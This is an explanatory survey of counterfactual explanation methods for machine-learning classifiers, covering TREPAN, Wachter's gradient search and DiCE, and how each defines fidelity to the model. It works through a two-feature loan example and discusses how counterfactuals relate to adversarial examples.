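# Counterfactual explanation methods for classifiers and how they define fidelity to the model

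## Classifiers, counterfactuals and the older meaning of fidelity

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to differ for an automated decision to go the other way. For example, a bank's software refuses a loan, and the applicant learns that the same application would have succeeded with a salary of $35,000 instead of $32,000. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) use this case in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* and add that the same man may have a second counterfactual, a salary of $33,000 together with more than five years in employment. Machine learning researchers have built many methods for finding such altered inputs, mostly for neural networks, whose parameters are too numerous and entangled for anyone to read as reasons. The methods search in different ways, and researchers also differ in how they define fidelity, or faithfulness,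 the property of being true to the model.

### Basic terms

A classifier is a function *f* that assigns each input *x* to one of several classes. The input is a list of features, such as an applicant's income and savings or the pixels of an image. Most classifiers compute a score or a probability and then apply a cutoff. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes. With two features, one can plot inputs as points on a plane and the boundary as a straight or crooked line. With fifty features, the boundary is a surface in fifty-dimensional space.

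A counterfactual for *x* is an altered version *x′*, offered to show what would have changed the decision. It is valid if the classifier gives *x′* the intended other class, and a method's flip rate is the share of its proposed counterfactuals that are valid. A valid counterfactual can still be useless. For example, raising the income on an application to ten million dollars produces a valid counterfactual for almost any refused applicant. Methods therefore look for small changes, measured by a distance *d*(*x*, *x′*). The familiar choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between features. Another is the sum of the absolute differences. Both depend on the features' units, so a change of one year in employment counts as much as a change of one dollar in salary unless the features are rescaled.

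Counterfactuals that make only small changes can also mislead, because image classifiers sometimes change their decision after an alteration so slight that a person sees no relevant difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Some methods guard against this by requiring plausibility, the degree to which a counterfactual resembles real data of the target class. A plausible counterfactual can still lack fidelity, however, if it gives a false picture of what the classifier responds to.

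How a method searches depends on its access to the classifier. A black-box method can only run the classifier on inputs it chooses and read the results. Each run is called a query. Other methods also use the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the score changes as the input changes. Computing it requires access to the model's internals. A gradient describes the score only near one input, so to learn about inputs farther away, a method has to evaluate the classifier there.

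### The two claims in a nearest counterfactual

Among all valid counterfactuals, the obvious one to want is the nearest. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, write it as

*x\** = arg min *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*),

that is, the input at the smallest distance from *x* among all those that the classifier puts in a different class.

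To call an input the nearest counterfactual is to claim that it flips the decision and that no nearer input does. A single query settles the first claim. Dasgupta and colleagues spell out that the second requires every point in the open ball around *x*, out to the distance of the counterfactual, to keep the original label. When features take continuous values, that ball contains infinitely many inputs. One query can refute the second claim by finding a nearer input that flips the decision, but no finite number of queries can establish it unless something else is known about the shape of the function.

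Dasgupta and colleagues propose a less strict measure of faithfulness. For a counterfactual, they use *sufficiency*, the probability that an input drawn from the ball has the same label as *x*, where the draw follows the distribution of data that the system will meet in practice. Sufficiency can be estimated by sampling. If a thousand draws from the ball all keep the label, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such inputs flip. But even when sufficiency is exactly 1, there can be a nearer counterfactual in a part of the ball where data never fall, and the measure changes when the population changes. They also prove that samples cannot always distinguish a faithful explainer from an unfaithful one. In their construction, two explainers give identical explanations on every finite sample, with probability 1, although one is perfectly faithful and the other scores only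 0.5. This problem arises when every input has its own explanation, as is usually the case with counterfactuals.

### A loan classifier with two features

A small classifier makes the difficulty concrete. Let *x*₁ be an applicant's yearly income and *x*₂ the applicant's savings, both in units of ten thousand dollars. The score is

*s* = *x*₁ + 2·max(0, *x*₂ − 1) − 3,

and the lender approves the loan when *s* is at least 0. The term max(0, *x*₂ − 1) is zero until savings pass $10,000 and rises steadily after that. Modern neural networks consist largely of units of this form, so the formula is in effect a network with one such unit.

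The applicant is at (2, 0), with an income of $20,000 and no savings. The score is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1, which means refusal. Raising *x*₁ alone by 1 brings the score to 0 and flips the decision. So does raising *x*₂ alone by 1.5, because this adds 2·(1.5 − 1) = 1 to the score. White and d'Avila Garcez call the smallest change in one feature that flips the decision, with all the others fixed, a *b-perturbation*. This applicant has two, 1 for income and 1.5 for savings.

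The applicant could also change both features at once, and comparing those changes requires the whole boundary. Where savings are at most 1, the max term is zero and the boundary is the vertical line *x*₁ = 3. Where savings exceed 1, setting *s* to zero gives the sloping line *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 5. The two pieces meet at the corner (3, 1). The closest point to the applicant on the vertical piece is (3, 0), at distance 1. The closest on the sloping piece is the foot of the perpendicular from (2, 0), which is (2.6, 1.2), at distance 3/√5, or about 1.34. The corner is further away than either, at about 1.41. Moving along the boundary from (2.6, 1.2) in either direction therefore increases the distance at first, with no local sign that a closer point exists elsewhere. Both points are locally nearest, but only (3, 0) is the nearest counterfactual.

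The gradient at the applicant's position is (1, 0). The score rises with income at rate 1 and does not respond to savings, because the max term is flat below 1. A method that judged the features by this gradient would report that savings are irrelevant, even though $15,000 of savings would have secured the loan with no change in income. Small black-box probes fail in the same way, because adding $5,000 to the applicant's savings leaves the score at −1.

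Suppose a search returns (2.6, 1.2) and its user wants to test whether any nearer input flips the decision. Approved inputs fill about 7% of the disc of radius 1.34 around the applicant. Fifty random queries spread evenly over the disc would miss all of them only about one time in fifty, so in two dimensions the user would probably soon discover that a nearer input exists. If the classifier had eighteen more features that didn't affect the score, the disc would become a ball in twenty dimensions. Approved inputs would fill less than one part in 6,000 of that ball, although the classifier would be no more complicated. The user could read the network's weights instead of sampling, but an exact search of this kind has been proved hard for neural networks in general.

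### Fidelity as agreement between rules and network

The word "fidelity" is older than counterfactual methods. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers working on rule extraction tried to translate whole trained networks into rules or decision trees that a person could read. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) surveyed the field in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* and explained its motive, which was that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Others judged extracted rules by the survey's standard for years afterwards.

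That standard has four parts, as Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, restates it. Fidelity is how well the rules mimic the network. Accuracy is how often the rules classify new cases correctly. Rules are consistent if different training sessions lead to rules that classify test cases alike, and comprehensibility comes down to counting the rules and the conditions in each. For fidelity Zhou gives the usual definition as a formula. With *f*_N for the network, *f*_R for the extracted rules and *X* for a set of test inputs,

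fidelity = 1 − Prob{*x* ∈ *X* : *f*_R(*x*) ≠ *f*_N(*x*)}.

Fidelity here is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network agree, whether or not the network is right. If the network refuses a qualified applicant, a faithful rule must refuse that applicant too, and Zhou points out that fidelity and accuracy then conflict. A rule set that corrects the network's errors may be the better classifier, but it no longer describes how the network works. He advised dropping fidelity as a criterion when the aim is a good, readable classifier, and dropping accuracy when the aim is to understand the network, which is also the aim of counterfactual explanation.

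In a small enough case, fidelity can be perfect. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes a network with five yes/no inputs, weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and an output that switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Three rules describe it completely. The output is on if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all true, or if 1 and 2 are true and 5 is false, or if 1 and 3 are true and 5 is false. There are only 32 possible inputs, so anyone can check the rules against all of them. But the number of candidate rules of this kind grows quickly with the number of features. With *n* yes/no features there are 3ⁿ, because each feature can appear as true, appear as false or be absent, so twenty features give about 3.5 billion. A complete list is impossible when features have continuous values.

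Andrews and colleagues sorted the methods by how they treat the network. Decompositional methods extract rules for each unit inside it and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as opaque and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. Pedagogical methods, of which TREPAN is the best known, are the easiest to apply to other kinds of classifier.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) introduced TREPAN, which produces a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the classifier. The surrogate is a decision tree, a series of tests on the features that leads each input to a leaf with a class label. Ordinary tree-learning programs work from a fixed set of labelled examples, so they have too few examples at nodes deep in the tree. Craven and Shavlik saw that a trained network removes this limit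 because it can label any new input.

The procedure starts by running the network on its own training examples and keeping the network's labels in place of the true ones. The tree is at first a single leaf. From then on TREPAN repeatedly picks a leaf to expand, always the one that promises the largest gain in fidelity. It ranks each node *N* by

reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*)),

the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node times the fraction of those on which the tree currently disagrees with the network. A node where the tree is badly wrong about very few inputs can therefore wait indefinitely.

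To choose a test for the node, TREPAN gathers at least 1,000 inputs that reach it, generating new ones if there are too few training examples. In the loan example, a node might hold the applicants with income below 3 and savings of at least 1. TREPAN would sample values of both features within those limits, following each feature's distribution in the training data, and record the network's label for each generated applicant. It then picks the test that best separates the labels and tries to improve it by adding conditions. The final test has the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold", which can replace many ordinary rules.

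TREPAN stops expanding a node when nearly all the inputs that reach it seem to belong to one class. It keeps querying the network until it establishes, at a chosen confidence level, that the majority class makes up at least a share 1 − ε of the node. The 1996 experiments used an ε of 0.05 and a confidence level of 95%. Under the formula in Craven's thesis, those settings require 52 inputs with the same label and none with another. A leaf that meets this test may still contain a region, with up to a twentieth of its inputs, where the network predicts a different class. TREPAN also limits the overall size of the tree so that people can read it.

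Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples they had held back from the extraction. In his thesis, Craven repeated the measurements with a revised version of the program, a minimum of 10,000 inputs per node instead of 1,000, and two more tasks.

| Task | Fidelity in the 1996 paper (at most 15 internal nodes) | Fidelity in the thesis (at most 31 internal nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 94.1% | 96.0% |
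| Recognising promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Recognising protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Party of a member of Congress, from votes | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| Stress in English words | – | 91.0% |
| Faults in telephone lines | – | 89.3% |

All four repeated figures rose, although the trees hardly grew and two of them shrank slightly on average. The rise is more likely due to the larger samples and the changes to the program than to tree size.

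These percentages depend on where the test inputs come from. Craven measured fidelity on real held-out cases so that each kind of input would count in proportion to how often it occurs. He chose the sampling distribution for the same reason, since he doubted that a tree small enough to read could match a network everywhere and wanted it to match where the data are. When he had TREPAN draw its queries evenly over the input space, fidelity on real cases fell clearly in three of the six tasks, most of all for telephone faults. The normal procedure also had a weakness on that task. It draws each feature more or less independently, but telephone measurements depend strongly on one another, so many of the invented cases were combinations that never occur. TREPAN did better on this task with no invented inputs at all.

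### Agreement rates and the boundary

An agreement rate is an average over inputs, and most inputs usually lie far from the decision boundary, where even a crude imitation can match the classifier. For example, if a lender's classifier refuses nine applicants in ten, the rule "refuse everyone" agrees with it 90% of the time, which is in the range that TREPAN reached. But that rule has no decision boundary, so it can't be used to generate counterfactuals.

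Craven's own experiments include a much better surrogate, which he made by applying TREPAN to a network that controls the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. For each car, the network estimates the long-run value of stopping at the next floor and of carrying on, and the controller takes the option with the higher value. A tree with only four internal nodes chose the same action in 89.4% of situations when all traffic was downward, and in 90.8% and 91.9% under two mixed traffic patterns. Craven then plotted the network's two values for a random sample of situations from the downward pattern. The disagreements were tightly clustered along the decision boundary, where stopping and carrying on have equal value.

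Results were similar, but with lower fidelity, for a second network, which forecast the dollar–German mark exchange rate. Its tree agreed with the network on the direction of the next day's move about 80% of the time, and adding nodes barely improved this. Yet trading on the tree's forecasts would have earned nearly the same profits as trading on the network's. Craven's explanation is that the network's forecasts cluster around zero, so its decision flips between "up" and "down" in many places, and the tree follows large moves much better than small ones.

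He found both results reassuring because the tree had captured the overall structure and its errors mostly had little consequence. That is a fair reading for someone who wants to run lifts or trade currencies. But a counterfactual has to be accurate about where the decision changes, and that is the part the tree gets wrong. This is partly why White and d'Avila Garcez based their fidelity measure on distances to the decision boundary. They credit rule extraction with the demand that explanations come with such a measure.

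A surrogate that agrees with the loan classifier on most applicants can still give some of them a counterfactual much farther away than necessary. Suppose the surrogate is the single rule "approve if income is at least 3", and applicants are spread evenly over incomes from 0 to 4 and savings from 0 to 1.5. The rule and the classifier agree on about 96% of them. For the applicant at (2, 0), the rule even gives the correct nearest counterfactual, (3, 0). For an applicant with the same income but savings of 1.2, whose true score is −0.6, the rule still requires an income of 3, a change of 1. That counterfactual is valid, but the closest point on the classifier's boundary is (2.12, 1.44), only about 0.27 away. This applicant would be told they needed $10,000 more income, when they were $1,200 of income and $2,400 of savings short of a loan.

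If the rule's threshold moves from 3 to 2.9, agreement drops only to about 95%, but the counterfactual for the applicant at (2, 0) becomes (2.9, 0), where the real score is −0.1. If she raises her income to $29,000 and reapplies, the lender refuses her again.

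## Gradient search for the smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual taken from a surrogate can fail to change the real classifier's decision. Searching the classifier itself removes that risk. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a search that uses the same kind of optimisation used to train neural networks, and many later methods start from its formula.

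### Explanations for people affected by automated decisions

The proposal came out of a debate among lawyers and computer scientists over whether the European Union's newly adopted General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it created no binding right, because it mentions an explanation only once, in Recital 71, which is not legally binding. Its rules on automated decisions also apply only where software alone makes the decision and the result has legal or similarly significant effects. Even a binding right would have met practical obstacles, since a network's internal state is extremely hard to explain to a layperson and companies want to keep their algorithms secret.

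Wachter and colleagues therefore named three reasons the affected person would want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and she learns that £45,000 would have been enough. She can check whether the bank had her income right, dispute the decision, or wait for a pay rise, all without a description of the network's internals. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to give such statements for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including decisions outside the GDPR's narrow definition.

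The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a similar view. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit scoring case, it required companies to explain which personal data they had used and how. It added that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficient explanation, and that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This wording allows counterfactuals but doesn't require them.

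The form of the statement comes from philosophy, where David Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the possible world most like ours in which S is the case. Wachter and colleagues instead fix the result and look for the smallest change to the facts that would bring it about, which they call the closest possible world. They add that several fairly close worlds may help a person more than the single closest one, because some facts about people can't change.

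### The objective and the search loop

Training a network means looking for weights that make its outputs match the labels in the training data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and look instead for an input *x′* whose score matches a chosen target *y′*. They write the problem as

arg min over *x′*, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The squared term measures how far the score is from the target, *d* measures how far the input has moved from *x*, and the positive number λ sets their relative weight. Maximizing over λ makes the sum infinite for every input whose score misses the target, so the solution is the input with the smallest *d* among those that hit the target exactly. In practice, the search approximates this by raising λ in stages.

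Wachter and colleagues start with an initial *x′* and a modest λ. They compute the gradient of the sum with respect to *x′*, move *x′* a little in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeat until the sum stops falling. They then raise λ and descend again, until the score is close enough to the target. Because a descent can end in a local minimum, they run the procedure from different random starting points and keep the best result. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts the step size for each variable, but found that any optimiser able to train the network seemed to work equally well.

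The loan example shows why λ has to grow. Take the applicant at (2, 0), with an income of $20,000 and no savings, and let only the income change. A rise of *a* gives a score of *a* − 1, and the lender approves at 0, so the search minimises

λ(*a* − 1)² + |*a*|.

Raising the income reduces the error term but increases the distance term, and the two effects balance at *a* = 1 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1 the search stops at *a* = 0.5, halfway to the boundary. With λ = 10 it stops at 0.95, and with λ = 100 at 0.995. If λ is 0.5 or less, the search leaves the income unchanged.

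No finite λ brings *a* to exactly 1, so the user has to set a tolerance. In this example, an applicant who followed the result for λ = 100 would raise her income by $9,950, and the lender would still refuse her because she was $50 short. To be sure of a valid counterfactual, the search has to aim slightly past the cutoff and then query the classifier to confirm the decision. Starting with a very large λ doesn't solve the problem, because the distance then has almost no effect at first and the descent heads for whatever part of the boundary is closest to its starting point.

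Random restarts matter when the score is flat. Suppose the applicant's income is fixed and only savings can change. The gradient for savings is zero at (2, 0), so a descent from the applicant's position never moves. A run that starts with savings of $20,000 does move, because the score has a slope there, and it approaches the boundary, ending just under the required $15,000.

If both features can change and *d* is the sum of the absolute differences, searches from different starting points can end near an income of $30,000 or near savings of $15,000, with the other feature unchanged in each case. These two changes are the applicant's b-perturbations. The method selects the income change because it is smaller, but Wachter and colleagues suggest that the other minima can serve as alternative explanations.

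### Law-school grades and diabetes risk

Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a neural network that predicts a law student's first-year grade from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). They report two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and 941 weights. With three inputs, two such layers would give 521 weights and three would give 941, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.

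The predicted grades are normalised so that 0 is the average, and the search asked what would have to change for a student's prediction to be 0. For students above the average, the counterfactual therefore describes a worse result. The first version of the paper gives these figures for four students, with race coded as 0 or 1:

| Predicted grade | Student's data | Plain Euclidean distance | Same distance, race restricted to 0 or 1 | Features divided by their standard deviations |
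|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 | exam 30.5, GPA 3.3, race 0 | exam 30.7, GPA 3.7, race −0.65 | exam 31.2, GPA 4.4, race 0 | exam 33.0, GPA 3.3, race 0 |
| 0.26 | exam 36, GPA 3.9, race 0 | exam 39.2, GPA 2.6, race 2.02 | exam 38.2, GPA 1.2, race 0 | exam 32.4, GPA 3.8, race 0 |
| 0.11 | exam 36, GPA 2.6, race 0 | exam 35.8, GPA 2.3, race 0.49 | exam 35.4, GPA 1.8, race 0 | exam 34.2, GPA 2.6, race 0 |
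| 0.11 | exam 36, GPA 2.7, race 0 | exam 35.8, GPA 2.4, race 0.53 | exam 35.4, GPA 1.8, race 0 | exam 34.0, GPA 2.7, race 0 |

The search can produce a meaningless race value such as −0.65 because it varies race like any other quantity and the network accepts any number as input. Wachter and colleagues first dealt with this by running the search twice, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the closer result. Plain Euclidean distance still favoured large changes in GPA, because GPA varies over a much smaller range than exam scores. One student's counterfactual had a GPA of 4.4, above the top of the usual American scale. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removed both problems for these four students. Race stayed at 0, and GPA hardly changed.

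The search also failed to find the nearest counterfactual for the second student. It stopped at a Euclidean distance of 4.0 from the student when race was free to vary, but found a solution at 3.5 when race was restricted. The unrestricted search could also have reached that closer solution, so if both solutions reached the target score, the unrestricted search had settled in a worse local minimum despite the restarts.

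The journal version of *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box*, published in 2018, uses a different set of students and a different preferred distance. It adds up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ.

The MAD of a feature is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median in the data. A few extreme values barely affect it. Summing absolute changes also favours counterfactuals that alter few features. On the sloping part of the loan boundary, for example, minimising Euclidean distance gives (2.6, 1.2), which changes both income and savings, while minimising the sum of absolute changes gives (2, 1.5), which changes only savings. If more than half the people share a value for a feature, its MAD is zero and the formula needs a substitute for it.

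With this distance, GPA stayed the same for all five students in the journal version, but race changed for some. According to one Black student's counterfactual, she would have had an average prediction if her exam score were 33.5 and she were white. Another student's counterfactual has the same form. In the first version, Wachter and colleagues remarked that race had little effect after rescaling, but all four students in that version had race coded as 0. The dependence on race appeared only when they explained predictions for students coded as 1. When race could vary continuously, the search still returned fractional values such as 0.1, so race still had to be restricted to 0 or 1.

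Their other network estimates the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from measurements such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The search looked for feature values that would give a risk score of 0.5, keeping each feature within the range seen in the training data. For two of the three people quoted, only the insulin level changes, to 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. For the third, both glucose and insulin change. Each result is written as a single sentence that gives the new score as 0.51, presumably because the search stopped within its tolerance of 0.5. These sentences are identical in both versions of the paper, although the first version describes ten input variables and an unweighted distance, while the second describes eight variables and the MAD weighting. The journal version more likely corrected the description than reported a new experiment.

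All these searches assume that a person could change one feature and leave the rest alone. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that some people want to check their records for mistakes, and an error in one entry needn't come with an error in another. The defence is weaker for people who want advice, because raising their income may take a new job and several years, which would change other features too.

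### Validity as fidelity

Wachter and colleagues give no formula for fidelity, but their method implies that a counterfactual is faithful if it is valid, meaning that it flips the model's decision. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) state this idea openly in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. They call counterfactuals "always truthful" to the model because counterfactuals report its direct outputs, and contrast them with surrogate explanations, which misdescribe the model to some degree. On this view there is no agreement rate to estimate, and a method can check each counterfactual and discard any that are invalid.

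This guarantee covers a single input, but readers will usually take the sentence to mean more. For example, they may assume that every change it mentions was needed. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes a loan applicant who receives a close counterfactual that differs from the nearest one only by also changing her gender from female to male. She would conclude that her gender had counted against her, even though the classifier ignores it. Freiesleben argues that a counterfactual at the minimum distance contains no such unnecessary changes, while one that is merely close shows only that its changes were enough to flip the decision.

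Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. In the law-school table, the student with a predicted grade of 0.26 would have had an average prediction with a higher exam score of 38.2 and a GPA of 1.2, or with a lower exam score of 32.4 and almost the same GPA. Both statements are true of the network to within the tolerance, but someone who saw only the first might think that a better exam result lowers the prediction. Validity doesn't prevent such misreadings, and some later authors argue that it isn't enough for fidelity.

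### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues noticed that security researchers were already solving the same problem. DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. They called such an altered image "a counterfactual by a different name", but saw two differences. Attackers used distance measures that favoured tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a useful explanation changes few features. Adversarial images also seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they didn't describe a possible world. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better characterise real images. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*,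 still say that standard gradient search on images is prone to producing adversarial examples.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Another team had shown that changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image. Such a change is as sparse as possible and easy to see, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images can also belong to possible worlds, since some still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. Browne and Swift argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and that they differ only in whether the input features mean anything to people. People talk about income when they discuss loans, but nobody recognises a building by the redness of one pixel.

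If they are right, a better search over pixels won't produce explanations, and the search would have to be over meaningful features inside the network. In their invented example, a neuron usually responds to hubcaps. The network labels an image "building" because the neuron's activation is 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. They concede that such neurons are hard to find. Researchers have found one that responds to several kinds of sports balls, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

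Freiesleben disagrees that the objects are the same. He reserves the word "counterfactual" for the nearest input that gets a different classification from *x*. He defines an adversarial example as any input within some distance ε of *x* that gets a different classification, where that classification is wrong. It needn't be the nearest such input. To show that the definitions differ, he imagines a perfect image classifier that gives every image its true label. Given an image of a 3, the closest image that the classifier labels a 9 is a counterfactual, and it really shows a 9. No adversarial example exists for this classifier, because it makes no mistakes.

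His account also explains why the same formula tends to yield explanations for loan data and attacks for images. The training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and real images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label therefore probably lies where the network had no training data and is unreliable. Loan data have fewer features and simpler relations among them, and methods for them often add constraints that keep the search near real cases. He argues against Browne and Swift by citing attacks on tabular data that alter features experts consider irrelevant, and image counterfactuals that seem meaningful although their makers never looked for concepts inside the network.

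The perfect classifier shows that the concepts differ, but Freiesleben's test requires a true label for the altered input, and he accepts that some inputs have none. Browne and Swift observe that when an institution uses a classifier to decide who gets credit, no independent fact determines what the right decision would have been. If an invented applicant with an income of $30,000 has no true label, nobody can say whether approving her is a mistake. Freiesleben's example of an attack on a lender is easier to recognise. An applicant falsely adds two pets to her form, and the classifier approves her because it counts pets. This is an attack because she lies and the feature is irrelevant, but a tabular search would find the same change without any intent to deceive.

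Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms mathematically. They assumed that near the input the score is linear, *f*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*x* + *b*. With squared Euclidean distance and a fixed λ, Wachter's sum then has an exact minimum. Writing *m* for the gap *y′* − *f*(*x*) between the target and the present score, the change to the input is

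δ = λ*m* / (1 + λ‖*w*‖²) · *w*.

DeepFool's step is −*f*(*x*)/‖*w*‖² · *w*. If the target score is 0, Wachter's change also follows the gradient *w* and approaches DeepFool's as λ grows. For the loan applicant, DeepFool raises the income by 1 in a single step, while Wachter's search raises it by 0.99 at λ = 100. Pawelczyk and colleagues attach λ to the distance instead of the error. They report that the two changes are exactly equal at a particular nonzero λ, but their formula gives equality only as λ shrinks to zero. They make a similar comparison with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also moves the input along *w* under the same assumption. Their bounds on the differences are tighter for inputs whose score is close to the target.

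Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the algorithms on census, bail and credit data, using logistic regression and neural networks. For each person, they ranked the features by how much the counterfactual search and the attack changed them, and measured how well the rankings agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between Wachter's search and the two gradient-based attacks averaged 0.92 to 0.95 on the census data. On the same data, agreement between gradient-based methods and methods that search through a generative model was 0.63 to 0.86. The algorithms therefore find similar changes, but the changes are not necessarily adversarial in the usual sense, because a person can easily see that someone's working hours or education have changed. The experiments also let every feature vary, as an attacker would, while a lender giving advice would hold some of them fixed. It therefore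 remains open whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are "tricking their own models", as Pawelczyk and colleagues ask.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, use the same gradient searches to find both adversarial examples and counterfactuals. They run the searches from training examples while the network is still learning. As the adversarial example, they take the last step at which no feature has changed by more than a small ε, so the input is still nearly identical to the original, and they train the network to keep the original label there. They count the result of a search as a counterfactual once the probability of the target class passes a threshold, and a separate part of the training objective compares it with real data of that class.

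Altmeyer and colleagues separate adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change, which they note differs from Freiesleben's criterion of misclassification. Their networks resisted adversarial attacks better than conventionally trained ones. On seven of nine data sets, their counterfactuals were also closer on average to real examples of the target class. Because the training also optimizes directly for that closeness, we can't tell from the figures alone how much the adversarial examples contributed.

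### DiCE and sets of different counterfactuals

A single counterfactual may be useless to the person who receives it. Advice to change her house rent, for instance, doesn't help someone who can't move. Mothilal and colleagues therefore built DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, which looks for *k* counterfactuals at once. Random restarts can also produce several, but they often lead to the same place. DiCE instead minimises

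(1/*k*) Σ loss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ *d*(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − λ₂ det(*K*),

where *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the counterfactuals and *K* is a table of how similar they are to one another, with entries *K*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + *d*(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)). The determinant of *K* is zero if two of the counterfactuals are identical, and it rises towards 1 as they all move apart. For two counterfactuals at distance *D* from each other it equals 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)². In the loan example, proposing an income of $30,000 twice gives a determinant of 0. Proposing that income once and savings of $15,000 as the alternative gives about 0.92, if *d* is the sum of absolute changes.

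Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared error with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *z*·*s*), where *s* is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability and *z* is 1 or −1 depending on the desired class. If the desired output is a probability of 1, squared error keeps falling as the change grows, long after the decision has flipped. The hinge loss reaches zero once the score is 1 past the boundary. This margin makes a valid result more likely, but it can increase the distance. If *s* is the loan score, only income can change and λ₁ has their usual value of 0.5, the minimum is at an income of $40,000, a rise twice as large as necessary. In a real application, the size of the overshoot depends on how the features and the score are scaled.

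The rest of the procedure resembles Wachter's. DiCE starts from random points and takes at most 5,000 gradient steps. It measures distance in units of MAD for continuous features and counts 1 for any change to a categorical feature, such as occupation. Users can fix a feature or limit its range. Altmeyer and colleagues describe how any search by gradient descent on the features can respect such limits by setting the gradient for a fixed feature to zero and moving a value that has left its range back to the limit. After the search, DiCE can also undo small changes to continuous features one at a time, as long as the decision stays flipped.

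Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on small networks for predicting income, bail, credit risk and loan repayment, using 500 people from each data set. They measured the share of requested counterfactuals that were valid and different from one another. DiCE stayed near 100% for up to ten counterfactuals per person, while versions without the diversity term fell behind as the number grew, especially on the bail data, which have only one continuous feature. DiCE does not perform this well on every classifier. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), its average validity under default settings was 96% or higher on three data sets but as low as 68% on hospital triage data.

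Many valid results also described impossible changes. On the income data, more than a third of the counterfactuals that altered a person's education either removed a degree or added one without increasing the person's age. A filter can remove these afterwards. Other results revealed something about the classifier, though nobody could act on them. In one bail case, changing only the defendant's race from African-American to Caucasian flipped the prediction.

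### Testing the picture of the local boundary

Mothilal and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who saw a few counterfactuals could guess how the classifier treats other inputs nearby. This tests fidelity across a region, whereas validity concerns only the counterfactuals themselves. In place of a person, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gave each new input the class of the closest example among the original input and the counterfactuals. They drew 1,000 random points around the original, within 0.5, 1 or 2 MAD for the continuous features, and compared the nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions with the network's.

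Because few of these points belonged to the counterfactual class, Mothilal and colleagues relied mainly on the F1 score for that class rather than a simple agreement rate. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision, the share of predicted members that belong to the class, with recall, the share of actual members that are correctly predicted. They compared DiCE with LIME, which fitted a linear surrogate near the input using 5,000 samples.

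On the income data, with four counterfactuals and points within 0.5 MAD, DiCE had an F1 score of 0.44 and LIME had 0.19. The four examples approximated the boundary better than a surrogate fitted to thousands, though a score of 0.44 is still far from accurate. DiCE also did better in most other settings. The exception was the loan-repayment data at 0.5 MAD with ten counterfactuals, where low recall brought its F1 score below LIME's. Its precision there was still 0.61, against 0.19 for LIME, which assigned most points to the counterfactual class.

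The diversity term probably wasn't responsible. Versions of the method without it had similar F1 scores except on the loan-repayment data, and two counterfactuals were often nearly as informative as a larger set. "Nearby" is also loosely defined in this test, because the limit in MAD applies only to continuous features. Categorical features take any value with equal probability. The income data have two continuous and six categorical features, so a test point could have almost the same age and working hours as the original person but a different occupation, education, race, sex, marital status and type of employer.

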